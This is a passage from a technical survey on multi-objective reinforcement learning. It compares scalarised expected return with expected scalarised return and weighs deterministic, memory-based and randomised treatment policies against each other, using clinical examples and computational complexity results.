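The literature calls the utility of the average "scalarised expected return", or SER, and the average of the utility "expected scalarised return", or ESR. For a weighted sum they are equal, as Hayes and colleagues note, because a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sums. For other functions they can rank policies in opposite orders. This is what happens in White's example:

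| Policy | Value vector | Utility of the average (SER) | Average of the utility (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (30, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| One coin flip per patient, then always A or always B | (15, 15) | 15 | 0 |
| A coin flip between A and B at every visit | (15, 15) | 15 | about 12.2 |

If one coin flip decides each patient's treatment, every patient ends up with scores of (30, 0) or (0, 30), so the lower score is always 0. Always giving C is dominated by the coin flip on average scores, but it is better for every patient who cares about the lower score, because C keeps that score above 0.

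Flipping a coin at every visit is much better for patients, because each one receives a mixture of A and B. A patient's two totals still add up to 30, but chance makes one lower than the other. The lower total averages about 12.2, which is better than treatment C provides. The other scheme harms patients because a single draw commits each patient to A or B for good.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows the same reversal with a smoother utility function, Nash welfare, which is the sum of the logarithms of the two totals. Nash welfare rewards balance without ignoring the higher score. In the paper's two-step example, when the utility is applied to the average totals, an even random draw between two extreme actions scores $\log 25$, while the best deterministic policy, a compromise action, scores only $\log 16$. When the utility is calculated for each outcome and then averaged, the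 compromise action still scores $\log 16$, but the draw falls to $\log 9$.

A treatment can be a gamble even when the policy is deterministic. Roijers and colleagues give an example that closely resembles White's, except that the chance comes from the patient's response. One action leads with equal probability to a state with a reward of (3, 0) at every later step or to one with a reward of (0, 3). The other action always leads to a state with a reward of (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, the value vectors are (13.5, 13.5) and (9, 9). If the utility is the product of the two totals, the gamble's average outcome has a utility of about 182, against 81 for the safe action. But every patient who takes the gamble gets a utility of 0. Banning randomised policies would not protect patients from this treatment, so the analyst has to judge individual outcomes.

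### Why a fixed rule is enough for individual outcomes

If the aim is to maximise the average of the utility, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any given stochastic one. To see why, imagine that a clinic makes all of a patient's random draws before treatment starts and seals the results in an envelope. The list in the envelope, together with the patient's history, then determines every treatment. Each possible list therefore corresponds to a deterministic policy, and the stochastic policy is a mixture of these. If list $i$ has probability $p_i$ and corresponds to the deterministic policy $\pi_i$, then

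$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G}^{\pi})\big] = \sum_i p_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G}^{\pi_i})\big] \le \max_i \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G}^{\pi_i})\big].$$

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so at least one list does as well as the random draw, and the clinic could use that list for everyone. When treatment has no fixed end, there are infinitely many lists and the average is an integral instead of a sum. Main and Randour prove the result for this case, for any measure of a complete course whose average is always finite.

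The argument fails for the utility of the average, because $u$ then applies to the mixture as a whole. In White's example, always giving A and always giving B each have a utility of 0, but mixing them is better than either because their averaged totals have a utility of 15.

The deterministic policy may need memory. A list of draws might prescribe A at the second visit and B at the fifth, even if the patient is in the same state both times. In White's example, coin flips at every visit give the patient about 12.2, and the best stationary deterministic policy gives 10. The deterministic policies that match or beat the coin flips vary the treatment over time, for instance by alternating between A and B.

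Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion by turning the problem into an ordinary MDP. They add the patient's accumulated rewards and the time to the state, and redefine the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the running total. The patient from the first section receives (0, 3) and then (3, 0). The utility is the lower of the two totals, which is 0 after the first step and 3 after the second. The redefined rewards are therefore 0 and 3, which add up to the correct utility of 3, whereas rating each step separately gave 0. Because the problem now has a single reward that adds up over time, some deterministic policy is optimal, provided that it can depend on the enlarged state.

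A policy that is best for individuals may look poor when policies are compared by their average scores. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) gives an example with a single decision among three actions. Utility is again the lower of two scores, and it is 0.3 for the first action and 0.1 for the others. If $x_1$ is the probability of choosing the first action, the average utility is $0.1 + 0.2x_1$, which is highest when the policy always chooses that action. However, a different policy dominates this one on average scores. An analyst who deletes every dominated policy before consulting patients would therefore delete the best policy for patients with this utility. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) proposes a different test for ruling out policies when individual outcomes matter.

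Ruling out randomisation can reduce the best achievable utility only if someone judges a policy by its average outcomes over many cases and their utility is not a weighted sum of the objectives. Even then, a deterministic policy with memory may avoid some or all of the loss.

### Which clinical questions are about averages

Most researchers who discuss the choice use medical treatment as their example of a decision where individual outcomes matter. Roijers and colleagues argue that each patient has only one course of treatment and is therefore "clearly interested" in the average of the utility. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about a patient who may have only one chance to select a treatment. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a treatment plan with a daily commute.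 A commuter makes the same journey hundreds of times and can sensibly care about the average, but a patient does not benefit from a good average across other people.

This reasoning applies to the choice of an antipsychotic. A patient who wants both tolerable symptoms and tolerable weight gain needs both from the same course of treatment. Roijers and colleagues call treatment an "excellent example" of a problem where mixture policies are inappropriate. For such a patient, a deterministic protocol loses nothing as long as it is allowed enough memory.

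The utility of the average suits someone responsible for a total. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* gives the example of a power plant with a legal limit on its emissions over a year. The hospital manager with limits on total relapses and total cost is in a similar position. If an expensive drug prevents more relapses, the cheapest way to meet both limits may be to give it to only some of the patients in the same state. A deterministic stationary protocol has to treat all these patients alike, so it may exceed one of the limits.

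A psychiatrist may use the same protocol for 1,000 people, but if each of them cares only about their own outcome and no shared limit applies, the right criterion is still the average of the utility rather than the utility of the average outcome. A single patient may still have good reason to care about averages. Someone who treats a migraine twice a month might accept drowsiness after some attacks and more pain after others, provided that neither is too bad over the year. A mixture of two drugs might suit them well, because the same person experiences both outcomes.

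Averages are also reliable only over enough cases. Suppose a clinic uses one coin flip per patient in White's example and judges itself by the lower of its two average scores for the year. With 100 patients, that lower score will be about 13.8 on average, close to the theoretical 15. With four patients, there is a one-in-eight chance that all receive the same treatment, which makes the lower score 0. A small clinic that relies on the utility of the average may be planning for a result it is unlikely to get in a given year.

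Some decisions involve more than one of these perspectives. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that assigns three employees to three tasks with different levels of toxic exposure. A large dose in one day can harm a worker immediately, which calls for judging each step. A month's doses can add up to a different kind of harm, which calls for judging each 30-day schedule. Low exposure over years can cause chronic illness, which calls for judging the long-run average. A drug that is dangerous in a single large dose and also accumulates in the body raises similar questions.

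Mertens and colleagues argue that planners should consider all three timescales at once and that existing methods do not. Kim and colleagues' framework partly does this. It applies one or more utility functions to each complete course, averages the results, and then applies another function to the averages. A health service could use the first functions to represent what patients want from their own treatment and the last to represent balance between groups of patients. If the last function is not a weighted sum, randomising may again be useful.

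### Fairness between groups

The case for randomising is strongest when the aim is to balance outcomes between groups, because the objectives then concern different people. Suppose two patients equally need the last dose of a drug. A fixed rule that picks one gives that patient a 100% chance of treatment and the other none, while a coin flip gives each a 50% chance. Only one patient is treated either way, but many people would consider the coin flip fairer.

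Siddique and colleagues study fairness using the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts the objectives' values from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights, so that the worst-off group counts most. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the policies in White's example score as follows:

- always A: $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 30 = 9$;
- always C: $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10 = 10$;
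- an even mixture of A and B: $0.7 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 15 = 15$.

The paper proves that for this function, and for concave welfare functions generally, some stochastic policy is at least as good as the best deterministic one. This result is weak on its own, because a deterministic policy is just a stochastic policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. A diagram in the paper shows that a stochastic policy can be strictly better, and the scores of 15 and 10 above confirm this. The paper also proves that the hull always contains a fairest policy. In White's example this is true only if the hull includes mixtures, since its two deterministic corners score 9 and treatment C scores 10.

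Their experiments covered a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, a resource-collecting game, and an online shop with seven products. They compared a learning method that used memory with a version that also used chance. Adding chance raised the hypervolume by 24% in the wildlife simulation and 20% in the resource game, but only 1% in the shop, far less than the variation between runs. The stochastic version also achieved the highest welfare scores. They say that random actions helped the method explore, so some of the improvement may have come from better learning. The experiments therefore do not show how much fairness a clinic would lose by removing the randomness from a policy it had already learned.

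The welfare function in this work applies to each group's expected total, so it measures the utility of the average. That is reasonable for a health service that wants two large groups of patients to benefit equally over several years, since each group's actual total will then be close to its expected total. It is less convincing if a single draw permanently decides which group gets the better treatment. Both groups have the same chance beforehand, but the draw leaves them with an unequal outcome such as (30, 0).

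## How memory and patient data can replace a coin flip

A clinic that isn't allowed to randomise can still follow a schedule that gives treatment A at some visits and treatment B at others. In White's example, this recovers almost all the benefit of randomising, but staff have to remember where each patient is in the schedule. A clinic can also use patients' measurements to decide who gets which treatment, which takes no memory. Both methods can match the average results of a coin flip, but they affect individual patients very differently.

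### Alternating between two treatments

In White's example, A earns (3, 0) at each visit, B earns (0, 3) and C earns (1, 1). Roijers and colleagues consider a policy that alternates between A and B, starting with A. The rewards from A arrive at the first, third and fifth visits and so on, so the discount factor shrinks them by $1, \gamma^2, \gamma^4, \dots$ The rewards from B arrive one visit later each time. The value vector is therefore

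$$\mathbf{V} = \left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two scores are (15.8, 14.2). They add up to 30, so they lie on the same line as the scores of mixtures of A and B. The first score is slightly higher because A comes first and earlier rewards count more.

Always giving C is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ on each objective. Alternation does worse on the second objective than on the first, so it dominates C if its second score is high enough:

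$$\frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3\gamma \ge 1+\gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At exactly one half, the two policies tie on the second objective and alternation is ahead on the first.

For some lower discount factors, a simpler schedule that gives A once and B ever after dominates C. It is worth $(3,\ 3\gamma/(1-\gamma))$, so this holds for any $\gamma$ from one third to two thirds. With $\gamma = 0.4$, for example, it is worth (3, 2) and C is worth (1.67, 1.67). Alternation is worth (3.57, 1.43), which does not dominate C. Below one third, no schedule dominates C, and only randomisation can. A patient who starts on A does worse than C on the second objective even with B at every later visit, and a patient who starts on B does worse on the first objective even with A at every later visit.

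Alternation is also better for individual patients than a coin flip. Rewards in White's example are certain, so every patient on the alternating schedule ends up with totals of (15.8, 14.2). The lower of the two totals averages about 12.2 with a coin flip at every visit, and is 0 with one flip per patient. If patients responded unpredictably to treatment, their totals would vary under any of these policies.

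Switching drugs at every visit would often be bad medical practice. In the *INTEGRATE* flowchart, an antipsychotic gets at least four weeks at a therapeutic dose before a change for lack of effect. A clinic could instead alternate between $n$ visits on A and $n$ visits on B, starting with A. This policy dominates C if $\gamma^n \ge 0.5$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, blocks of six visits are worth (19.6, 10.4), which just dominates C's (10, 10), but blocks of seven are worth (20.3, 9.7), which does not. Longer blocks reduce the second value because the patient waits longer for the benefits of B.

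Alternation also requires that the same choice come up again. White's example has only one state, so the choice always recurs. If A were an irreversible operation, there might be no later visit at which to choose B and restore the balance.

### Which trade-offs a schedule can reach

Every schedule that uses only A and B lies on the line from (30, 0) to (0, 30) when $\gamma = 0.9$. A simple procedure finds a schedule for any point on that line. It starts with $x$ equal to the target for the first objective. At each visit, if $x$ is at least 3, it gives A and subtracts 3 from $x$; otherwise it gives B. It then divides $x$ by $\gamma$, to express the remaining target in terms of the next visit, and repeats.

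The procedure works if the remaining target never exceeds $3/(1-\gamma)$, the most the remaining visits can supply. Giving A cannot push it above that limit. After B, the remaining target is below $3/\gamma$, which is within the limit if $\gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. The error after $n$ visits is then at most $3\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, which tends to zero. Deterministic schedules therefore reach every point on the line when $\gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$.

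For a target of (15, 15) with $\gamma = 0.9$, the procedure gives A for six visits, B for five, A at the twelfth, and then B until the 71st. The first score is 14.998 by the end of the twelfth visit.

With a lower discount factor there are gaps. *Subsums of Null Sequences* (2020) gives the general rule that sums of selected powers of a number $r$ fill a whole interval if $r$ is at least one half, and otherwise form a Cantor set, which has gaps at every scale. Nitecki (2011) explains in *Subsum Sets* that a gap appears whenever one term is larger than all the later terms put together.

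Suppose $\gamma = 0.4$. Giving A at the first visit adds 3 to the first objective, while giving it at every later visit adds only $1.2 + 0.48 + \dots = 2$ in total. A patient who starts on A scores at least 3 and one who starts on B scores at most 2, so no schedule of A and B gives a score between 2 and 3. The choice at the second visit leaves smaller gaps in the same way, from 0.8 to 1.2 and from 3.8 to 4.2.

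The balanced point (2.5, 2.5) falls in the largest gap. Someone who judges by the lower of the two averages can get 2.5 with a coin flip but at most 2 without one, even if the schedule also uses C. Ruling out chance therefore lowers this person's best achievable utility by a fifth, however much memory the protocol has.

A discount factor of 0.4 would be strange for monthly visits, since it makes next month less than half as important as this one. Short courses of treatment are a more realistic source of gaps. With five visits and no discounting, a schedule using only A and B can score 6 or 9 on the first objective, but not 7.5. The most balanced schedule gives A twice, B twice and C once, for a total of (7, 7). Memory is most useful in long-term care, because a single decision leaves nothing to alternate.

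Similar results hold for more than two treatments. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) summarises them for repeated games. In these games the players face the same choice in every round, as the clinic does in White's example. Sylvain Sorin showed in 1986 that deterministic sequences reach every mixture if the discount factor is high enough. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin later stated that a discount factor of $1 - 1/L$ is enough when the set of possible results has $L$ corners, which gives one half for two corners and two thirds for three.

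Fudenberg and Maskin also proved that, with sufficiently patient players, a sequence can reach its target while the value of the remaining rounds stays close to the target throughout. The schedule for (15, 15) above lacks this property. After six visits on A, the rest of the patient's treatment is worth (1.8, 28.2), because almost all of it will be B. A patient who reviewed the plan then might reasonably object. Under alternation, the remaining treatment is always worth (15.8, 14.2) or (14.2, 15.8), both close to the target.

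### How much memory is needed

To alternate, a clinician has to know only which treatment the patient had last. That takes two memory states, meaning two possible values of whatever the protocol remembers. More memory gives a better balance:

| Policy in White's example, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Memory states | Value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 1 | (10, 10) |
| Repeat A, B | 2 | (15.79, 14.21) |
| Repeat A, B, B, A | 4 | (15.08, 14.92) |
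| Repeat A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B | 8 | (15.02, 14.98) |
| Flip a fair coin at every visit | 1 | (15, 15) |

No finite number of memory states gives exactly (15, 15). A deterministic schedule with finite memory must eventually repeat, and the two scores of a repeating schedule are equal only if $\gamma$ solves a polynomial equation with integer coefficients and a constant term of 1 or −1. No such equation has 9/10 as a solution. But with four memory states the lower score is already within 0.1 of the target, a difference few clinicians would care about.

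In other problems, the memory required depends heavily on the target. Delgrange and colleagues give an example that can be read as a choice between a drug and an operation. Each attempt with the drug succeeds half the time, and after a failure the clinician can try again or operate. If a hospital wants to operate on a share $0.5^k$ of patients and cure the rest with the drug, it can randomly select that share for immediate surgery and keep trying the drug on everyone else. Without randomizing, it can try the drug up to $k$ times on each patient and operate on those it hasn't cured, which requires keeping count of the attempts.

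To follow the deterministic rule, staff must count failures from 0 to $k$, which takes $k+1$ memory states. (Delgrange and colleagues say $k$ in the example, but a later remark of theirs implies $k+1$.) Operating on 12.5% of patients requires counting up to three failures, and operating on about 0.1% requires counting up to ten. The rule also cannot produce a share such as 20%, because the only choice is how many failures to allow. The strike-bound commuter in the earlier example from Main and Randour has the same difficulty. Trying the train once or twice before cycling is easy to remember, but some trade-offs require a random choice between such plans.

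Memory can do more than replace chance if the objectives are not sums of discounted rewards. In another example from Delgrange and colleagues, a policy's two scores are its probabilities of ever reaching each of two goals. Deterministic policies without memory achieve (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). A deterministic policy that remembers whether it has visited a certain state achieves (1, 0.8). No mixture of the memoryless policies can match this, because a mixture that scores 1 on the first goal must score 0 on the second. Memory helps here because reaching the same goal twice earns nothing extra, so the best action can depend on what has already happened.

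To compute such policies, Delgrange and colleagues add the memory to the model. Each state $s$ becomes several states $(s, m)$, one for each memory state $m$. At every step the policy chooses an action $a$ and the next memory state $m'$. The probability of moving to $(s', m')$ is the original $T(s,a,s')$, because memory does not affect how the patient responds. A deterministic stationary policy in the enlarged model corresponds to a deterministic policy with memory in the original one, so methods that search for stationary policies can also find policies with memory.

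With two memory states, White's example becomes a model with two states, $(s,1)$ and $(s,2)$. Each has six choices, one for each combination of the three treatments and two next memory states. Alternating between A and B is the policy "in memory state 1, give A and go to 2; in memory state 2, give B and go to 1". There are 36 deterministic stationary policies instead of three, and with eight memory states there would be about 110 billion.

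Analysts can reduce the number by restricting how memory changes, for example by allowing only a counter that never goes down. Such a counter is enough for the surgery example, but it rules out alternation, which has to return to its first memory state. Extra memory makes a protocol longer as well as harder to compute. With two memory states, a policy table that had one line per state needs up to twice as many lines.

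A small amount of memory may be enough in practice. Delgrange and colleagues tested this on a polling benchmark, a scheduling model with 233 states. They compared the Pareto front of all policies with the fronts of three deterministic classes: policies without memory, policies that remember which goals they have reached, and policies with two memory states that can switch only once. Both kinds of memory were noticeably better than no memory. The single switch did better than remembering the goals, although remembering the goals would be enough for an optimal policy if randomisation were allowed.

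A policy with one switch consists of two fixed rules and a condition for moving from the first to the second, which is how many treatment guidelines already work. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one instance of one benchmark, and the paper shows it in a chart without measuring the gain.

### Letting differences between patients decide

In the surgery example, chance still determines who has an operation, through the patients' responses to the drug. Differences in patients' measurements can also replace a coin flip. If exactly half of patients have a blood measurement above some level, a rule that gives A to those above it and B to the rest gives each treatment to half of the patients, without using memory.

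Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, proved a general theorem of this kind. It concerns models without atoms, an atom being a single state that has a positive probability. For discounted rewards, the conditions are:

- there are finitely many objectives, with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1;
- patients arrive according to one fixed distribution, which gives every single state probability zero;
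- whatever the present state and action, every single next state also has probability zero;
- the states and actions form standard Borel spaces, a technical condition that ordinary numerical measurements and finite lists satisfy.

Under these conditions, for every policy, even one that uses both chance and memory, there is a deterministic stationary policy with exactly the same value vector. In the 1950s, Aryeh Dvoretzky and colleagues proved this for a single decision. Before 2018, Feinberg and Piunovskiy proved a version for repeated decisions in which the deterministic rule could change over time. The 2018 theorem shows that the rule doesn't have to change.

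Suppose the clinic in White's example takes a new blood measurement at each visit, unrelated to treatment and equally likely to be above or below some level, and gives A if it is above and B if it is below. This rule is deterministic and stationary, and its value vector is (15, 15). But each patient's experience is the same as with a coin flip at every visit, so the lower of the two totals still averages only about 12.2. If the clinic instead used a permanent characteristic, such as the exact time of birth, half the patients would get A for life and half B, and everyone's lower total would be 0. (A permanent characteristic violates the third condition, although it still gives the same average values in this simple example.) Using patient data in this way preserves only the averages, whereas the alternating schedule gives every patient a balanced result.

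The value vector also depends on the mix of patients. The theorem shows that the averages match for one arrival distribution, so the same rule may produce a different balance between the objectives at a hospital with different patients.

Strictly speaking, medical records never meet the conditions, because staff round every measurement. Many patients weigh 80 kg to the nearest kilogram, so that value has a positive probability. Rounding matters little if there are many small groups. For example, if the last two digits of record numbers are evenly spread, a clinic can use them to set the share of patients who get A in steps of 1%. Large groups cause more trouble because a deterministic stationary rule has to treat everyone in the same state alike, such as all patients whom the model describes only as "relapsed".

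A rule based on record numbers, such as "give A if the last digit is even, otherwise B", is formally deterministic. A pharmacist can predict every order, and an auditor can replay every decision without stored random draws. But the rule still works as a lottery, because two patients with the same illness and preferences can get different treatments only because their record numbers end in different digits. Anyone who thinks a coin flip is unfair or unethical here has the same reason to object to this rule.

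The digit may even be worse than a coin flip, because staff know in advance which treatment it will select. A clinician who favours A could delay registering a patient until the next number is even. A ban on randomisation therefore does not guarantee equal treatment, and a committee that wants it should also require a medical reason for every distinction in the protocol.

Choosing patients by medically relevant measurements can do better than a lottery. Suppose a hospital can afford a relapse-preventing drug for 50 of 100 patients. Half the patients have a 40% risk of relapse and half have a 20% risk, and the drug halves either risk. Choosing 50 patients at random prevents 7.5 relapses on average. Giving the drug to the 50 at higher risk prevents 10 on average, and the hospital can explain the choice to those who miss out. If a protocol seems to need a coin flip because many patients share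 a state, an analyst should first check whether the state leaves out useful information.

The theorem does not guarantee that the deterministic policy is readable. To reproduce the averages of a coin flip, a rule may have to switch between A and B many times as a measurement rises, for instance by giving A when the weight in tenths of a kilogram is even. A short list of thresholds could not express such a rule.

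### When memory stays readable

Clinicians can easily use memory that they can read directly from a chart, such as the drug a patient had last, the current dose, the number of drugs that have failed, and whether treatment is in its initial or maintenance phase. The rule that offers clozapine after two failures requires only a count of failed drugs. New York's triage rule for ventilators (discussed in a later section) compares a patient's present score with an earlier one. In each case, an auditor can check the remembered fact against a dated entry.

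A counter is easier to explain than memory states that a computer chooses, because each of its values has a meaning before the search begins and the computer's states may not. In the construction by Delgrange and colleagues, for example, "memory state 3" is only a label whose meaning depends on the policy that the search happens to find.

Some policies need to know how much a patient has already gained on each objective. Roijers and colleagues describe a final decision between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5), for someone who judges by the lower of the two totals. A patient with (5, 0) so far should choose (0, 5), which gives (5, 5) instead of (9, 4). A patient with (3, 3) should choose (4, 4), which gives (7, 7) instead of (3, 8). If the two histories are equally common, the lower of the two totals averages 6 under the rule that uses them and 5.5 under the best rule that ignores them, which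 always chooses (4, 4).

Röpke and colleagues handle such cases by giving the policy the running total of discounted rewards for each objective. A computer can keep these totals easily, but in a clinic someone has to score symptom relief and side effects at every visit, multiply each score by the right power of the discount factor, and add it to its total. An auditor who questions one decision has to check every earlier score. An arithmetic error of 0.2% could also change the treatment in the schedule for (15, 15), where the remaining target at the twelfth visit is 3.006, just above the threshold of 3.

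A rule based on running totals is sometimes easy to state. In White's example, the clinic could give whichever treatment helps the objective with the lower total so far, starting with A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this produces A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B, the eight-visit schedule in the table above. If the clinic continues, the totals approach (15, 15). Small errors in the totals do little harm, because they change the choice of treatment only when the totals are nearly equal, and later visits correct any imbalance.

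Patients and clinicians could probably follow the reasoning that relief has fallen behind, so the next treatment should favour it. They would still need a computer to keep the totals, or a printed schedule in place of the totals. A schedule works in White's example because the rewards are certain. If patients respond unpredictably, the right treatment depends on each patient's own totals, so the protocol has to include the calculation or use a cruder fact, such as whether side effects were a problem at the last visit.

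## How deterministic Pareto fronts are computed

The best protocols are much harder to find when policies must be deterministic. If policies can randomize, a computer can quickly decide whether any policy meets a given pair of targets. For deterministic policies, researchers have to choose between exact methods that sometimes run for hours and faster ones that can miss part of the Pareto front.

### Why ruling out chance makes the search hard

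Suppose a hospital sets a minimum for average symptom relief and another for average freedom from side effects. If the protocol may use chance, an analyst can check these targets with a linear program, which looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the discounted numbers of times $y(s,a)$ that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. In White's example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the visits add up to 10. To reach 15 on both objectives, the analyst needs non-negative numbers with

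$$y_A + y_B + y_C = 10, \qquad 3y_A + y_C \ge 15, \qquad 3y_B + y_C \ge 15.$$

The only solution is $y_A = y_B = 5$ and $y_C = 0$. Dividing each value by the total number of visits gives the policy, which chooses A or B with probability one half each time. In a model with several states, further equations make the visits to each state match the flow of patients into it.

Delgrange and colleagues note that for a fixed number of objectives such methods run in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The whole front is also easier to explore when policies may randomize. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows this for long-run average costs. As with discounted rewards, each corner of the front is a deterministic policy, and with $S$ states and $A$ actions it has at most $S(A-1)$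 neighbouring corners on the front. With 100 states and three actions, a corner has at most 200 neighbours, out of about $5 \times 10^{47}$ deterministic stationary policies.

A deterministic stationary policy must take the same action every time it visits a given state. A linear program can't express that condition, because a point halfway between two valid solutions is usually not valid. Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a policy can meet given targets is NP-complete, even with two objectives. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed policy meets the targets, but most researchers believe no algorithm can find one that does in polynomial time for every model.

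The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. Suppose a hospital has 15 patients in groups of 3, 5 and 7, and patients within a group are in the same state. It has to give a new drug to exactly 8 patients and the old drug to the rest. A deterministic stationary protocol gives everyone in a group the same drug, so there are eight possible protocols, which put 0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 or 15 patients on the new drug. The quota of 8 is possible because $3 + 5 = 8$. A quota of 9 would be impossible, although a randomized protocol could meet it on average by giving the new drug to everyone in the group of 7 and, with probability 0.4, to each patient in the group of 5.

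In the model, a patient belongs to one of three groups, with probabilities 3/15, 5/15 and 7/15. The two objectives are the probabilities of getting the new drug and the old drug, with targets of 8/15 and 7/15. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, a policy that reaches both targets must meet them exactly. Any subset-sum problem can be rewritten this way, so a fast method for finding protocols that meet the targets would also solve subset-sum problems quickly. Each extra group doubles the number of protocols, and 30 groups allow more than a billion. Memory doesn't help here, because each patient faces only one decision.

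This quota is easy to handle however many groups there are. The computer can go through the groups and keep a list of the totals reached so far: first 0 and 3, then 0, 3, 5 and 8, and so on. With 15 patients, the list never has more than 16 entries. The problem is hard when the numbers have so many digits that different combinations rarely give the same total, so the list keeps doubling. Rounding the totals keeps the list short but introduces a small error.

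### Accepting a small error

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) builds an algorithm on this kind of rounding. The algorithm looks for a deterministic policy, possibly with memory, that maximises one expected total while keeping one cost within a limit. This is difficult because separate branches of treatment share the limit, so whether the group of 5 can have the new drug depends on what the hospital gives the other two groups.

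To separate the branches, McMahan attaches a demand $v$ to each state, which is the value that the policy still has to earn on average from there. An action then consists of a treatment and a new demand $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state, and it has to satisfy

$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v_{s'} \ge v.$$

The algorithm chooses the lowest-cost action that meets the demand for value. If value means the share of patients on the new drug, a demand of 8/15 at the start can be met by setting a demand of 1 for the groups of 3 and 5 patients and 0 for the group of 7. Choosing these demands is as hard as the subset sum problem, so the algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the running total.

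The resulting policy respects the limit and comes within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. With $H$ decisions and rewards no larger than $r_{\max}$, the running time is at most proportional to

$$\frac{H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

The guarantee requires finitely many states and actions and a known model. It covers problems with a fixed number of decisions, and an extension covers discounted problems. The cost at each step must be computable from the costs of later steps, as it is for an expected total or a limit that every possible course of treatment must respect. The rewards can't be extremely large, though a second version of the algorithm allows large rewards if none is negative. The result settled a question that had been open for almost 25 years.

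A polynomial-time algorithm can still take very long to run. For 12 visits, 100 states, three drugs, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about $10^{21}$ steps, which would take about 34,000 years at a billion steps a second. With 10 states, it would take about four months. These are worst-case figures that ignore constant factors, so a real run could be much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is fast enough to use.

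The policy would also be awkward to use on a hospital ward, because staff would need to know each patient's current demand as well as the patient's state. Each chart would need an entry such as "remaining treatment must be worth 4.2", which an auditor could check only by recomputing the number.

The 2024 algorithm handles a single limit of this kind. With two, even finding a deterministic policy that respects both is NP-hard. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this by letting the policy exceed each limit by up to $\varepsilon$. The resulting policy has at least the value of the best policy within the limits. The new algorithm works for any fixed number of limits and, unlike the earlier one, also covers limits on the probability of a bad outcome. But its running time grows as the sixth power of the number of states with one limit,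 the tenth with two and the fourteenth with three.

Exceeding a limit may be unacceptable if the hospital has no more of the drug. If it has 8 courses and $\varepsilon$ is 2 courses, the algorithm might return the protocol that uses 10. The hospital could set the limit at 6 to keep use within 8, but the best protocol within that limit treats only 5 patients, so the algorithm guarantees no more than 5 even though 8 could have had the drug.

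### Yes-or-no variables

Delgrange and colleagues look for exact answers with a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables have to be whole numbers. For each state and action they add a variable $a_{s,\alpha}$ that is 1 if the policy takes action $\alpha$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The variables for each state have to add up to 1. In the quota example, let $a_3$, $a_5$ and $a_7$ be 1 for the groups that get the new drug. The two targets then become

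$$3a_3 + 5a_5 + 7a_7 \ge 8, \qquad 3(1-a_3) + 5(1-a_5) + 7(1-a_7) \ge 7.$$

A solver typically starts by allowing fractions, which turns the problem back into an ordinary linear program. One answer is $a_7 = 1$, $a_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}$ and $a_5 = 0$, which amounts to a randomised policy. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one with $a_3 = 0$ and one with $a_3 = 1$. The first has no whole-number solution, because 5 and 7 can't make 8. The second has the solution $a_5 = 1$ and $a_7 = 0$. In larger problems the solver can often discard a whole branch at once, because even its fractional solution isn't good enough.

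When treatment has several steps, the program also has to work out the policy's value. For each objective $j$ that the policy should maximise, it uses a variable $x_j(s)$ for the value from state $s$ and $x_j(s,\alpha)$ for the contribution of each action:

$$x_j(s,\alpha) \le \sum_{s'} T(s,\alpha,s')\,[R_j(s,\alpha,s') + x_j(s')],$$
$$x_j(s,\alpha) \le U_j(s)\,a_{s,\alpha}, \qquad x_j(s) \le \sum_{\alpha} x_j(s,\alpha).$$

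Here $U_j(s)$ is an upper bound on any policy's value. The first line limits an action's value to its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The second line sets the contribution of every unused action to zero, so only the chosen action counts towards the state's value. A last constraint requires the value at the start of treatment to reach the target.

This setting has no discounting, so if a policy can keep a patient in one state forever without any reward, the first constraint for that state reduces to $x \le x$, which any number satisfies. Delgrange and colleagues add constraints to detect such loops. They also give a smaller version of the program, based on expected visit counts like the linear program above. It was faster on almost every benchmark where they could use it.

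Each run of the solver produces one policy, so computing a front takes many runs. The search starts with a rectangle that contains all possible value vectors and finds the policy in it with the highest weighted sum of the objectives. It marks everything that this policy dominates as achievable, and everything in the rectangle with a higher weighted sum as unachievable. It then searches the remaining regions in the same way, ignoring any smaller than a chosen tolerance.

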